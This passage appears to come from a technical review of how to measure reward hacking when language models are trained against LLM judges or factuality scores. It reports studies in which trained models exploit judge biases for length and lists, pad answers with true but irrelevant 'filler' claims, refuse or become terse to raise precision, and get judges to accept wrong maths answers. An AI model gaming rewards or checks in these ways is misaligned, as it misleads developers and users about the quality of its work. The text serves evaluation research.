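Separate scores preserve the size of a difference, which makes them attractive for comparison with a factual check, but they depend on how the evaluator sets up the scale. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the rating scale, swapping the numbers for good and bad answers while keeping the meaning of the descriptions. The results of all seven judges shifted, even after accounting for how much each judge's scores varied when it rated the same thing again. Averaging scores from both directions reduced the problem without losing agreement with human ratings. Separate scores may have other faults of this kind, because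 most research on judges' biases has dealt with pairwise choice, as *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) points out.

Pairwise choice avoids the numerical scale and can detect differences too small to change a score. But a judge's slight, consistent preference for headings can decide every close comparison, and some evidence suggests that models learn to exploit pairwise rewards faster. The evaluator needs pairwise verdicts to calculate a win rate, but scoring each answer separately as well takes little extra work and shows whether the wins are narrow.

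### The training judge and a held-out judge

A high win rate from the training judge is unsurprising, because it measures how far training achieved its immediate aim. A judge held out of training can show whether the gain depends on the training judge's peculiarities. Laidlaw and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a held-out judge. If the training judge gives a win rate of 75% and the held-out judge 55%, much of the gain is probably specific to the training judge. If both give 75%, the answers may really be better, or the two judges may share a weakness.

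Judges often share weaknesses, but not always. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared five judges on pairs of answers, one shorter and one expanded. Llama and two Gemini models preferred the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the concise one. If training made answers longer to please a Gemini judge, a Llama judge would probably prefer them too, while Claude Sonnet 4 would be a harder test.

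*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that judges also tend to overrate text from their own model family, with Claude Sonnet as an exception. This bias should partly cancel when the trained model and its base belong to the same family. It can return if training has made the model write more like the training judge, so the held-out judge should come from a different family from the training judge.

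However, differences between judges' results can overstate self-preference. In Dubois and colleagues' data, Mistral Large had a win rate of 32.7% against GPT-4 Turbo when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and 45.5% when Mistral Large judged itself. Part of this gap reflects Mistral Large's general leniency towards GPT-4 Turbo's opponents, since it also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a win rate of 28.9%, compared with 19.3% from GPT-4 Turbo.

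Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) warn in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a score can move because the judge has changed, even when the answers haven't, and that a newer or larger judge isn't reliably better. Among successive sizes of Qwen3 from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion gave a robust improvement, and stronger judges still favoured answers for their position or for being long. An evaluator therefore has to score the base model's and the trained model's answers with the same version of the judge, because subtracting one version's score from another's would mix the change in the judge with the change in the model.

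### What controlling for length and format removes

*Auditing the Judge* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, describes HUB-J, a method for finding which kinds of presentation sway a judge. HUB-J uses cases where the judge and human raters disagree to identify features that could explain the disagreement. It then takes cases where they agree, rewrites an answer to change one feature, and checks whether the judge's choice changes. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports the preprint's figures. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 39.4% of GPT-4o's choices and an average of 28.6% across judges. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6% on average, a professional tone 15.4%, and jargon and narrative structure about 8% each. In separate tests, changes in length reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's choices. (The article's summary line gives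 28.6% as the mean for all five features, but the five figures in its text average 16%.) The article gives no reversal rate for unchanged answers, so some of these reversals may be due to ordinary inconsistency.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer judges are also susceptible. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) added citation-like material to one of two answers with the same content. On questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the added material 85.8% of the time. Source labels alone produced a strong effect, and extra length didn't explain the preference.

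For length, Dubois and colleagues estimate what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. They fit this model to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the evaluated model) = σ(θ + φ tanh(Δ/s) + ψγ)

Here σ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and θ is the evaluated model's advantage over its opponent. Δ is the difference in length between the two models' responses to a given prompt, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so a difference of 1,000 words counts for little more than one of 500 if both are large relative to s. In the last term, γ is the prompt's difficulty and ψ measures how differently that difficulty affects the two models. Setting Δ to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate.

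The control worked fairly well on GPT-4 Turbo, whose win rate against its ordinary answers had ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when verbose. With the control, the range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's controlled win rate still varied from 23% to 29% with the requested length. The correction also created a loophole. Cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters lowered its raw win rate to 3.7%, but a simple version of the regression attributed the losses to length and raised the rate to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced this to 12.2%.

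Dubois and colleagues also found that length control brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though chance could explain the rise (p = 0.07). As they acknowledge, Arena users may pay more attention to surface features than to facts, so a closer match with their votes isn't evidence of greater accuracy.

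Arena's operators used the same approach on those votes. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) added length, headers, bold text and lists to the site's Bradley–Terry regression. Length had by far the largest effect. Controlling for all four lowered GPT-4o-mini's ranking and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

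These corrections also remove some real quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides an answer's quality into a part that doesn't depend on length, such as trustworthiness, and the amount of information, which does. A regression on word count alone can't distinguish useful detail from padding. Li and colleagues concede that working through a problem step by step may make an answer both longer and better. Soumik's judges nearly always preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, which is sensible. Format raises the same difficulty. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined human preference data used to train reward models and found that when only one of two answers had a list-like structure, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time.

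If training has roughly doubled the length of every answer, a comparison of the trained model with its base will have hardly any pairs of equal length, so the length-controlled win rate is an extrapolation.

Length control can also hide the reward hacking an evaluator is looking for. Suppose a model wins 64% of comparisons against the base model, but only 51% after length control, and its accuracy has fallen. The judge preferred the model, probably because it wrote more, but an evaluator who compares accuracy with the controlled win rate alone would see almost no gain in judge preference. The raw win rate should therefore be the main measure of that gain, with the controlled rate reported beside it to help explain where the gain came from.

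A rewriting experiment gives a more direct answer than a regression. The evaluator has another model reformat the trained model's answers to match the base model's, without changing their claims, and then runs the judge again. The rewriter may leave traces of its own style, so Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrite each answer to add the feature being tested, rewrite the result to remove it, and compare the two rewritten versions. In their tests, judge and reward models preferred the version with more structure 89.5% of the time.

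Telling the judge to ignore presentation can reduce its bias, but it can also hide real differences in quality. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with worse citations in 50.5% of one set of pairs, and prompts against citation bias cut this to 0%. The same prompts made judges declare ties between answers that differed in quality, which the paper calls "resolution loss". If each tie counts as half a win, these ties pull the win rate towards 50% even when one model's answers are better.

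## Measuring the change in factual accuracy

An evaluator checks both models' answers against the facts and subtracts the base model's accuracy from the trained model's. This difference is the *factual change*, and it is negative if accuracy fell. The evaluator should check the same answers that the judge compared, because a fresh set could contain different errors and so wouldn't show whether a particular winning answer was wrong.

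### Matching short answers to a reference

If a question has one short answer, the evaluator can write it down in advance and compare the model's answer with it. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) required an exact match. This takes little compute and is transparent, but if the reference is "1858", an answer of "August 1858" fails. Many evaluators therefore show a language model the question, the reference and the answer, and ask whether the answer agrees with the reference. This is easier than judging an answer without a reference, because the grader doesn't need to know the correct answer already.

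The choice of grader can still affect measured accuracy. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and then the open model gpt-oss-120b to grade answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Switching graders changed up to a third of the labels, but the largest differences between models remained.

Graders usually mark each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", with the last covering replies such as "I don't know". "Accuracy" can therefore mean the share of correct answers among all questions or only among those the model attempted. The two measures can differ widely, as two methods for reducing false statements show. KnowRL's reward for a short answer includes 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues,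 2025) presents Binary RAR, which gives an answer 1 point if a checker finds nothing in it that contradicts documents from the web, and 0 otherwise, so declining also earns the point.

| Model and test | Declined | Correct, of attempted | Correct, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowRL's base model, SimpleQA | 10% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| KnowRL, SimpleQA | 93% | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Binary RAR's base model, PopQA | 8% | 22.3% | 20% |
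| Binary RAR, PopQA | 55% | 40.2% | 18% |

(SimpleQA and PopQA are sets of short factual questions. Some of the PopQA figures follow by arithmetic from the published ones.)

KnowRL's score nearly tripled on the measure its developers report, which excludes declined questions. But when Amatya and colleagues ran the released model on 500 questions, it got 2 right, compared with 9 for its base model. The reward helps explain the drop, because it gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Attempting a question therefore has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model is more than two-thirds likely to be right, which it rarely is on SimpleQA.

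Binary RAR lost far less. Its wrong answers fell from 71% of all PopQA questions to 27%, while its correct ones fell by about two percentage points. Chen, Asai and colleagues also told both models to guess when unsure, and the trained model got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% for the base model. The trained model had become more cautious without losing measurable knowledge, which neither version of accuracy could have shown.

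Whether the Binary RAR model is more accurate than its base depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which differs between a quiz and a pharmacy. A sensible default is to calculate the factual change from the share of all questions answered correctly, and to report the shares of wrong and declined answers for both models beside it.

### Checking long answers claim by claim

A biography or an explanation has no single reference answer to compare it with, so evaluators usually split it into claims and check each one. FActScore introduced this approach for biographies in 2023. A language model extracts statements that each contain one piece of information, a search finds documents about each statement, and a language model decides whether the documents support it. VeriScore, a later method, extracts only verifiable claims and searches the web instead of Wikipedia. If the documents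 support S of an answer's T claims, the answer's *precision* is S/T.

Precision gives every claim the same weight. In the telegraph example, all three of the base model's claims are true, so its precision is 100%. If the trained model's longer answer makes 20 claims and only the year is wrong, its precision is 95%. Precision drops only five points, even though the user asked for the year and got the wrong one. Matching to a reference would record a change from right to wrong, so it is the better check when the question has a definite answer.

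Precision also depends on how much a model says. Suppose a base model writes a biography containing 20 claims, of which 12 are true, and that training could change it in three ways:

| Biography | Claims | Supported | Supported and relevant | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 12 | 12 | 60% |
| Drops five false claims | 15 | 12 | 12 | 80% |
| Says much less | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80% |
| Adds 20 true but irrelevant claims | 40 | 32 | 12 | 80% |

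Each change raises precision by 20 points. Only the model that drops false claims has improved without any loss to the reader. The one that says much less cuts its false claims from eight to one, but also loses two thirds of its true ones. The one that pads its answer still makes all eight false claims. Precision alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Readers can identify the short answer by counting supported claims and the padded one by counting relevant ones.

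Real training runs produce similar differences. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with and without a check on a summary of the model's reasoning. On 100 biography prompts, the base model made 16.6 claims per answer, of which 28.7%, or about 4.8, were correct. Training without the summary check raised precision to 52.2% but reduced claims to 5.2 per answer, so the number of correct claims fell to about 2.7. Training with the check gave 8.0 claims per answer at 75.7% precision, or about 6.1 correct claims. Binary RAR resembles the model that drops only false claims. On biographies, it reduced claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

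Refusals also complicate this measurement, because precision is undefined for an answer without claims. Wang, Yang and colleagues count such an answer as correct when they report the share of answers without any error. That share rose from 5.0% to 44.2% in the better of those two runs, but their trained Qwen3-4B models refused about 30% of the biography prompts, so refusals could account for most of the rise. Amatya and colleagues instead give an answer without claims a precision of zero. One model they tested, trained with a method called FAITH, had learned to reply in about one word. Its precision on general instructions was 10.1% under their rule and 78.1% excluding answers without claims. Either rule is defensible, but an evaluator should state which one they use and apply it to both models.

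Some researchers combine precision with a form of recall that treats a fixed number of supported claims, K, as a complete answer. The combined score penalises one-word replies, but it depends on the choice of K. Amatya and colleagues found that changing K could shift the score for identical answers by more than 0.1. A plain count of supported claims doesn't require choosing K.

### When the factual score becomes the target

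A model can be trained to raise a factual score, just as it can be trained to raise a judge's score. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026, first released in 2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. Their base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they tested the trained models on six sets of prompts that call for long answers. They used GPT-4o to compare each trained model's answers with the base model's.

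One of their methods was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. For each prompt, they sampled ten answers and paired a high-precision answer with a low-precision one of similar length. After some supervised training and then DPO, the model's average precision was 22.8 points higher than the base model's, and its answers contained slightly more supported claims. But GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 37.8% of the time.

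They also used reinforcement learning, with this reward:

S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. The third is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful, and its W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the base model's and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance.

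| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision and detail has the highest precision and the second-most supported claims, but the lowest win rate in the table. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that it had padded its answers with true but general statements that were less relevant to the question. In an extreme case from their early experiments, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It called him an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about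 immigration law.

Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%, as long as the weight on detail (λ) was small or zero. The paper's main result, a gain of 23.1 points in precision with a win rate of 54.4%, comes from the model trained on precision and relevance, with λ set to zero. Using all three terms produced more detail but slightly lower precision and a lower win rate.

The win rate doesn't measure relevance alone, though. GPT-4o may have marked some answers down for their style or organisation, and the relevance term directly rewards beating the base model. The judge in that term was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the result does at least carry over to GPT-4o, which took no part in training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had no people check the answers, which they say costs about $4 per answer.

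Chen, Asai and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-8B on VeriScore alone. The share of false claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval also fell, from 54.7% to 42.2%. Binary RAR lowered the share of false claims further, to 37.5%, with a win rate of 53.9%. Its all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for padding an answer that contains an error with true statements. It can still encourage brevity, and the model learned to give very short answers when the penalty for moving away from the base model was too weak.

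*Learning to Reason for Factuality* also contains two comparisons with the opposite pattern, in which the judge, GPT-4o, preferred the less precise model. The reasoning model QwQ-32B won 68.0% of its comparisons with its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B, although its precision was 13 points lower. DeepSeek-R1 won 55.0% against DeepSeek-V3 with precision 10 points lower. QwQ-32B provided more supported claims per answer than Qwen2.5-32B (27.3 against 21.9), which may be one reason GPT-4o preferred it, but DeepSeek-R1 provided fewer than DeepSeek-V3. These results don't show that training against a judge caused the errors, since reinforcement learning for such models has mostly targeted maths and programming.

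### An attempt to reproduce the gains

Amatya and colleagues retrained five published factuality methods, including the one by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results. They then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on the same questions. Only FAITH, with its one-word biographies, and FactGRPO significantly beat the untrained base model. FactGRPO did so only in the combined score, by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that gain was no longer significant when K went from 20 to 23.

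The rerun is weak evidence against FactGRPO itself because it had only 400 training steps, compared with about 3,700 in the original, and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. In a test close to the original setup, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general instructions, roughly a tenth of the published gains.

The finding about the reward is more robust, because it follows from the formula. Amatya and colleagues call true but irrelevant statements *filler claims*, and found that the reward rose with their number. In the invented biography above, the base model's answer earns 12/21, or 0.57, from the first term of the reward. Adding 20 filler claims raises this to 32/41, or 0.78. With μ at 0.1, as in the original paper, the answer would lose at most 0.1 if the judge then rejected it, which is about half of what the padding gains. In one answer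 from the run without the relevance term, the model said it had no information about a garden designer named Diego Suarez and talked about garden designers in general. The answer earned 0.93 out of 1 for factuality.

But a reward that favours filler doesn't prove that training increased it, so an evaluator has to count filler in the base model's answers too. In the rerun, 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler claims, and the share was at least as high for the other methods that wrote at length. On general instructions, FactGRPO's precision was 62.4% and the base model's was 61.8%. After a language model filtered out irrelevant claims, FactGRPO's precision was 47.1% and the base model's was 49.1%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the reversed order shows that excluding irrelevant claims could reverse a conclusion. The filter also removes too much. Two people who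 checked a sample agreed with only 55% of its decisions to discard a claim.

On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO's share of correct answers was 23.1%, compared with 41.6% for the base model. Nearly all of this loss came from the preliminary supervised training, which had already lowered the share to 23.6%. The factual change is therefore about −18 points when measured against the original instruction-tuned model, but close to zero when measured against the checkpoint just before reinforcement learning.

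### Errors in the check itself

The two annotators labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. One reason is that VeriScore also rejects true claims when the search finds no evidence for them.

Such errors matter less for a difference than for a level, provided they affect both models equally. If the true precision is p, and the checker accepts a share a of true claims and a share b of false ones, the measured precision is

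b + (a − b)p

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.05, a true fall of 10 points is measured as 7.5. The measurement understates the change but gets its direction right. However, training may alter a. Suppose both models have a true precision of 60%, but the trained model mentions more obscure facts, so the checker finds support for only 70% of its true claims. Measured precision is then 50% for the base model and 44% for the trained model, a six-point fall even though true precision is the same.

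The sources used to check claims can change the measured result. When Amatya and colleagues verified biography claims against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that write at length, and FactGRPO went from slightly below the base model to significantly above it. Repeating the check with a second source is therefore worthwhile, because a change in accuracy that keeps its sign under both deserves more confidence.

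### Keeping the checker separate from the judge

If the same model judges which answer is better and which is more accurate, its errors affect both measurements. For example, a judge that wrongly dates the cable's first message to 1866 will prefer an answer that gives that date and also rate it as more accurate.

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini both to identify errors in the training answers and to score the trained models' factuality from 0 to 10. Their method, F-DPO, swaps the two answers in a training pair if the preferred one contains errors and the rejected one doesn't. They also based the win rate on GPT-4o-mini's factuality scores, counting a win when a model scored higher than one trained with ordinary DPO. The win rate therefore can't reveal when a judge prefers an answer despite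 its errors.

Qwen3-8B's reported gains are large on the paper's own test set, where its average score rose from 5.26 to 7.90 and the share of its answers scoring below 5 fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. On AlpacaEval's instructions, its average fell from 8.48 to 8.33, and the share below 5 rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. The scores also seem to mix accuracy with ethics. When the prompt asked for help breaking an agency's encryption, GPT-4o-mini gave a refusal a factuality score of 9 and an answer that complied a 1, on the grounds that the latter promoted illegal actions. A model could therefore raise its factuality score on such prompts by refusing more often.

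Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that the judge and the trained models may share failures. They report a correlation of 0.8 between GPT-4o-mini's scores and human ratings on a sample. Their most independent evidence comes from TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which have fixed answers and so don't need a judge. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on these questions from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. However, choosing among given answers is a different task from writing one.

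A general-purpose judge may also give accuracy very little weight. Chen, Asai and colleagues used one that rated the overall quality of answers from 0 to 10. In a worked example, they corrected a factual error in an answer, and the judge raised its score by only 0.1. One example is weak evidence about the average, but training Qwen3-8B against this judge raised the share of false claims in its long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%, which is consistent with the judge giving accuracy little weight. An evaluator who had used the judge's scores to measure accuracy would probably have missed this increase.

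A checker that uses a different model can still share the training reward's flaws. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different language models to extract and verify claims in training and in the final evaluation, which guards against the quirks of one model. But both setups followed VeriScore's procedure, so both gave credit for true statements about immigration law in an answer about Leon Wildes. A checker needs evidence that the judge didn't have, such as a reference answer or retrieved documents. It also needs to discount irrelevant claims by a method that the training reward didn't use. For a sample of claims from both models, a person who doesn't know which model made each claim can do this.

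## Subtracting the factual change from the judge's gain

Suppose an evaluator has both measurements for the same 1,000 questions. The judge prefers the trained model's answer 64% of the time, so the judge gain (ΔP) over an even split is 14 points. Accuracy falls from 70% to 67%, so the factual change (ΔF) is −3 points. A natural way to combine them is "preference minus degradation", which gives 14 − 3 = 11 points.

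That 11 is a discounted gain, ΔP + ΔF, which treats the lost accuracy as a penalty. It roughly measures how much the model improved overall, provided a point of accuracy is worth a point of judge preference. The unconfirmed gain, ΔP − ΔF, measures how much of the judge's gain is not confirmed by a gain in accuracy. Here it is 14 − (−3) = 17.

With ΔP fixed at 14, the two numbers move in opposite directions:

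| Factual change | Discounted gain (ΔP + ΔF) | Unconfirmed gain (ΔP − ΔF) |
|---|---|---|
| +14 | 28 | 0 |
| 0 | 14 | 14 |
| −3 | 11 | 17 |
| −14 | 0 | 28 |

The discounted gain would show the most reward hacking in the model whose accuracy rose 14 points, and none in the model whose accuracy fell 14 points.

The unconfirmed gain is 17 points, larger than the 14-point gain in judge preference (ΔP), because accuracy fell by 3 points. If accuracy had stayed at 70%, the unconfirmed gain would have been 14 points. An unconfirmed gain larger than ΔP always means that accuracy fell.

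### Win rates and accuracy have no common unit

The 17 also depends on how the evaluator expresses the judge's preference. Suppose there are no ties, and model A wins 60% of its comparisons with the base model and loses 4 points of accuracy, while model B wins 55% and loses 10 points.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate above 50% | 10 | 5 |
| Wins minus losses | 20 | 10 |
| Factual change | −4 | −10 |
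| Unconfirmed gain, using win rate above 50% | 14 | 15 |
| Unconfirmed gain, using wins minus losses | 24 | 20 |

Model B looks worse on the first scale and model A on the second, though the verdicts and the facts are the same.

Researchers use both scales. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) compares a tuned model with its base by win rate, counting ties as half a win. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) uses the "win difference", the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. If W, L and T are the shares of wins, losses and ties, the gain on the first scale is W + T/2 − 1/2. Since the shares sum to 1, this equals (W − L)/2, so the gain on the second scale is always twice as large.

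More generally, let k be the number of accuracy points that one point of win rate counts for. The unconfirmed gains are 10k + 4 for model A and 5k + 10 for model B, so A's is larger when k exceeds 1.2. The data don't determine k, so an evaluator who chooses a value is deciding how much a judge's preference matters compared with a correct fact.

If one model has both a larger judge gain and a larger loss of accuracy than another, it also has the larger unconfirmed gain, whatever positive value of k is chosen.

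### Pass rates on the same answers

The problem largely disappears if the judge and the factual check both mark each answer as right or wrong. A point on either scale then stands for ten answers in a thousand, and the answers on which the two agree cancel out. What remains is

judge's pass rate − accuracy = share of answers wrong but accepted − share right but rejected

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used this approach on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou ran two iterations of this loop with each of three random seeds. The hidden check compared the model's final number with the dataset's answer on 1,319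 separate test questions. Neither the prompts nor the training used those reference answers.

The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8% in training, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Subtracting the change in accuracy (−0.7 points) from the judge's gain (22.2 points) gives an unconfirmed gain of about 23 points. Zhou's headline figure is the "judge–truth gap" after training, which measures how far the judge overstates the trained model's accuracy and is about 74 points. About 51 of those points were there before training, because the judge already accepted 65% of the wrong answers, and the other 23 arose in training.

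Even when Zhou kept the original judge fixed, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89% on a subset of 128 questions. Training therefore didn't just make the judge more lenient, which was a possibility because the same model wrote and judged the answers. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before training, so length doesn't explain the rise. In a control run with the same algorithm and data, Zhou rewarded exact matches with the correct answer instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap changed by less than one point.

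The size of the effect depends a lot on the setup. The gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, and Zhou kept that share high by suppressing the model's step-by-step reasoning. When the model was allowed to reason on a related set of maths problems, base accuracy was 84% and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, where base accuracy was 89%, the gap was slightly negative.

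Zhou also showed the answers from one of the three runs to judges that had played no part in training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Unconfirmed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65% | 91% | 21 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 16 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 6 |

(The last column follows by arithmetic from the published rates and the average accuracy over three runs, so it is approximate.)

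All four judges, including two from other model families, accepted wrong answers as correct. A panel that accepted an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all did so passed 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% after. The Llama judge alone would still have shown an unconfirmed gain of about 6 points, compared with 21 for the training judge. Its gain was smaller partly because it also accepted a smaller share of right answers after training (65%, down from 75%), which held down its pass rate.

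The judge's instructions also matter. The Qwen3-4B judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing.

Results also vary between training runs. With Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, three of five runs had unconfirmed gains of 15 to 22 points, and the other two had slightly negative ones. Accuracy barely changed in any of the five.

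Even with pass rates, the result depends on the scale. If the judge's pass rate goes from 50% to 60% and accuracy from 80% to 90%, the unconfirmed gain is zero in percentage points. In odds, accuracy improved more, by a factor of 2.25 compared with 1.5 for the judge's pass rate. Economists face the same issue with difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts one group's change over time from another's. It assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the treatment. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) prove that this assumption holds under every order-preserving change of scale only under much stronger conditions. Percentage points are the sensible default here because they correspond directly to numbers of answers, but a judge's pass rate that starts at 95% can rise by only 5 points.

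### Equal differences from unequal parts

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, extended Zhou's work to reinforcement learning, training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K against several fixed judges. Each judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. Wang recorded accuracy and the judge's acceptance rate on the same 200 test problems, so the unconfirmed gain follows directly. Five of the pairings, after 150 steps, were:

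| Trained model | Judge | ΔP | ΔF | ΔP − ΔF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | +31 | −22 | 53 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | +34 | −8 | 42 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | +11 | 0 | 11 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | +21 | −18 | 39 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | +21 | −2 | 23 |

The two 1.5B models have the same judge gain, but one lost 18 points of accuracy and the other lost 2, and a loss of 2 points is within the margin of error for 200 problems. The 0.5B model trained against Qwen2.5-3B and the 1.5B model trained against Qwen2.5-1.5B have similar unconfirmed gains, 42 and 39, but the second lost more than twice as much accuracy. A developer deciding whether to release the second model would want to know about its 18-point loss, which can't be determined from the unconfirmed gain alone.

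Wang's judges scored each solution, and a solution passed if its score was above a threshold. For each pairing, Wang set the threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start, then kept it fixed. A lower threshold would have raised the initial pass rate and left less room for a gain. Changing the threshold between the base model and the trained model would have made the subtraction meaningless.

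A factual change of zero is also hard to interpret without knowing what training could have achieved. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the 1.5B model gained 5.4 points of accuracy on a larger set of 500 problems. The 0.5B model showed no detectable gain with that reward, so its flat accuracy when trained against the 7B judge isn't evidence that a better reward would have taught it more.

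### A judge that is stricter than the check

The unconfirmed gain can be positive even if the judge never overstates the model's success rate. In *SeekJudge*, for example, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The agents worked on tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, which uses programmed rules to check whether an attempt succeeded. These rules serve as the factual check here, though they test whether a task was done, not whether a statement is true.

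Wan and colleagues compared their own judge, SeekJudge, with two earlier ones, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. Each served as the reward in separate runs on the model Qwen3-VL-8B. Every training attempt also received a verdict from the rules. The changes in pass rate over 75 steps, averaged over three groups of tasks, were:

| Reward | Judge's rise | Rules' rise | Difference | Gap at start | Gap at end |
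|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge's pass rate started below the rules' pass rate and ended 17.7 points above it, so the final gap understates the change during training. SeekJudge's final gap of 12.4 points overstates the change, because 8.2 of those points were there at the start.

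OS-Themis passed fewer attempts than the rules throughout, but its pass rate rose faster than theirs. Either it accepted more failures by the end, which would be a sign of hacking, or it rejected fewer successes, which would mean its verdicts had become more accurate on the attempts it judged. The totals don't show which happened.

A small difference doesn't guarantee a good result, either, because a strict judge can avoid unconfirmed gains and still teach the agent very little. On separate test tasks, the agents trained with OS-Themis succeeded 25.6% of the time and those trained with CUAJudge 25.1%, although their unconfirmed gains were 2.9 and 25.0 points, respectively. SeekJudge's agents reached 31.6%.

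Wan and colleagues also trained agents on the rules. The unconfirmed gain was necessarily zero because the rules served as both the reward and the check. It would have been zero even if the agents had found a flaw in the rules. Such flaws exist. On another benchmark, a person reviewed 71 attempts on which the rules and a separate judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict was which, and agreed with the judge 48 times. Some of SeekJudge's 4.2 unconfirmed points may therefore be real successes that the rules missed.

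### Putting scores into standard deviations

Some judges can't mark answers as right or wrong, and a reward model's score has no natural unit. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) expresses both the proxy and the true reward in standard deviations, measured on a common set of answers from three instruction-tuned models. The average of two larger reward models stands in for the true reward. The paper's "excess rent" is the unconfirmed gain, measured in these standard deviations.

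They also express it as a share of the proxy gain, which they call the capture index:

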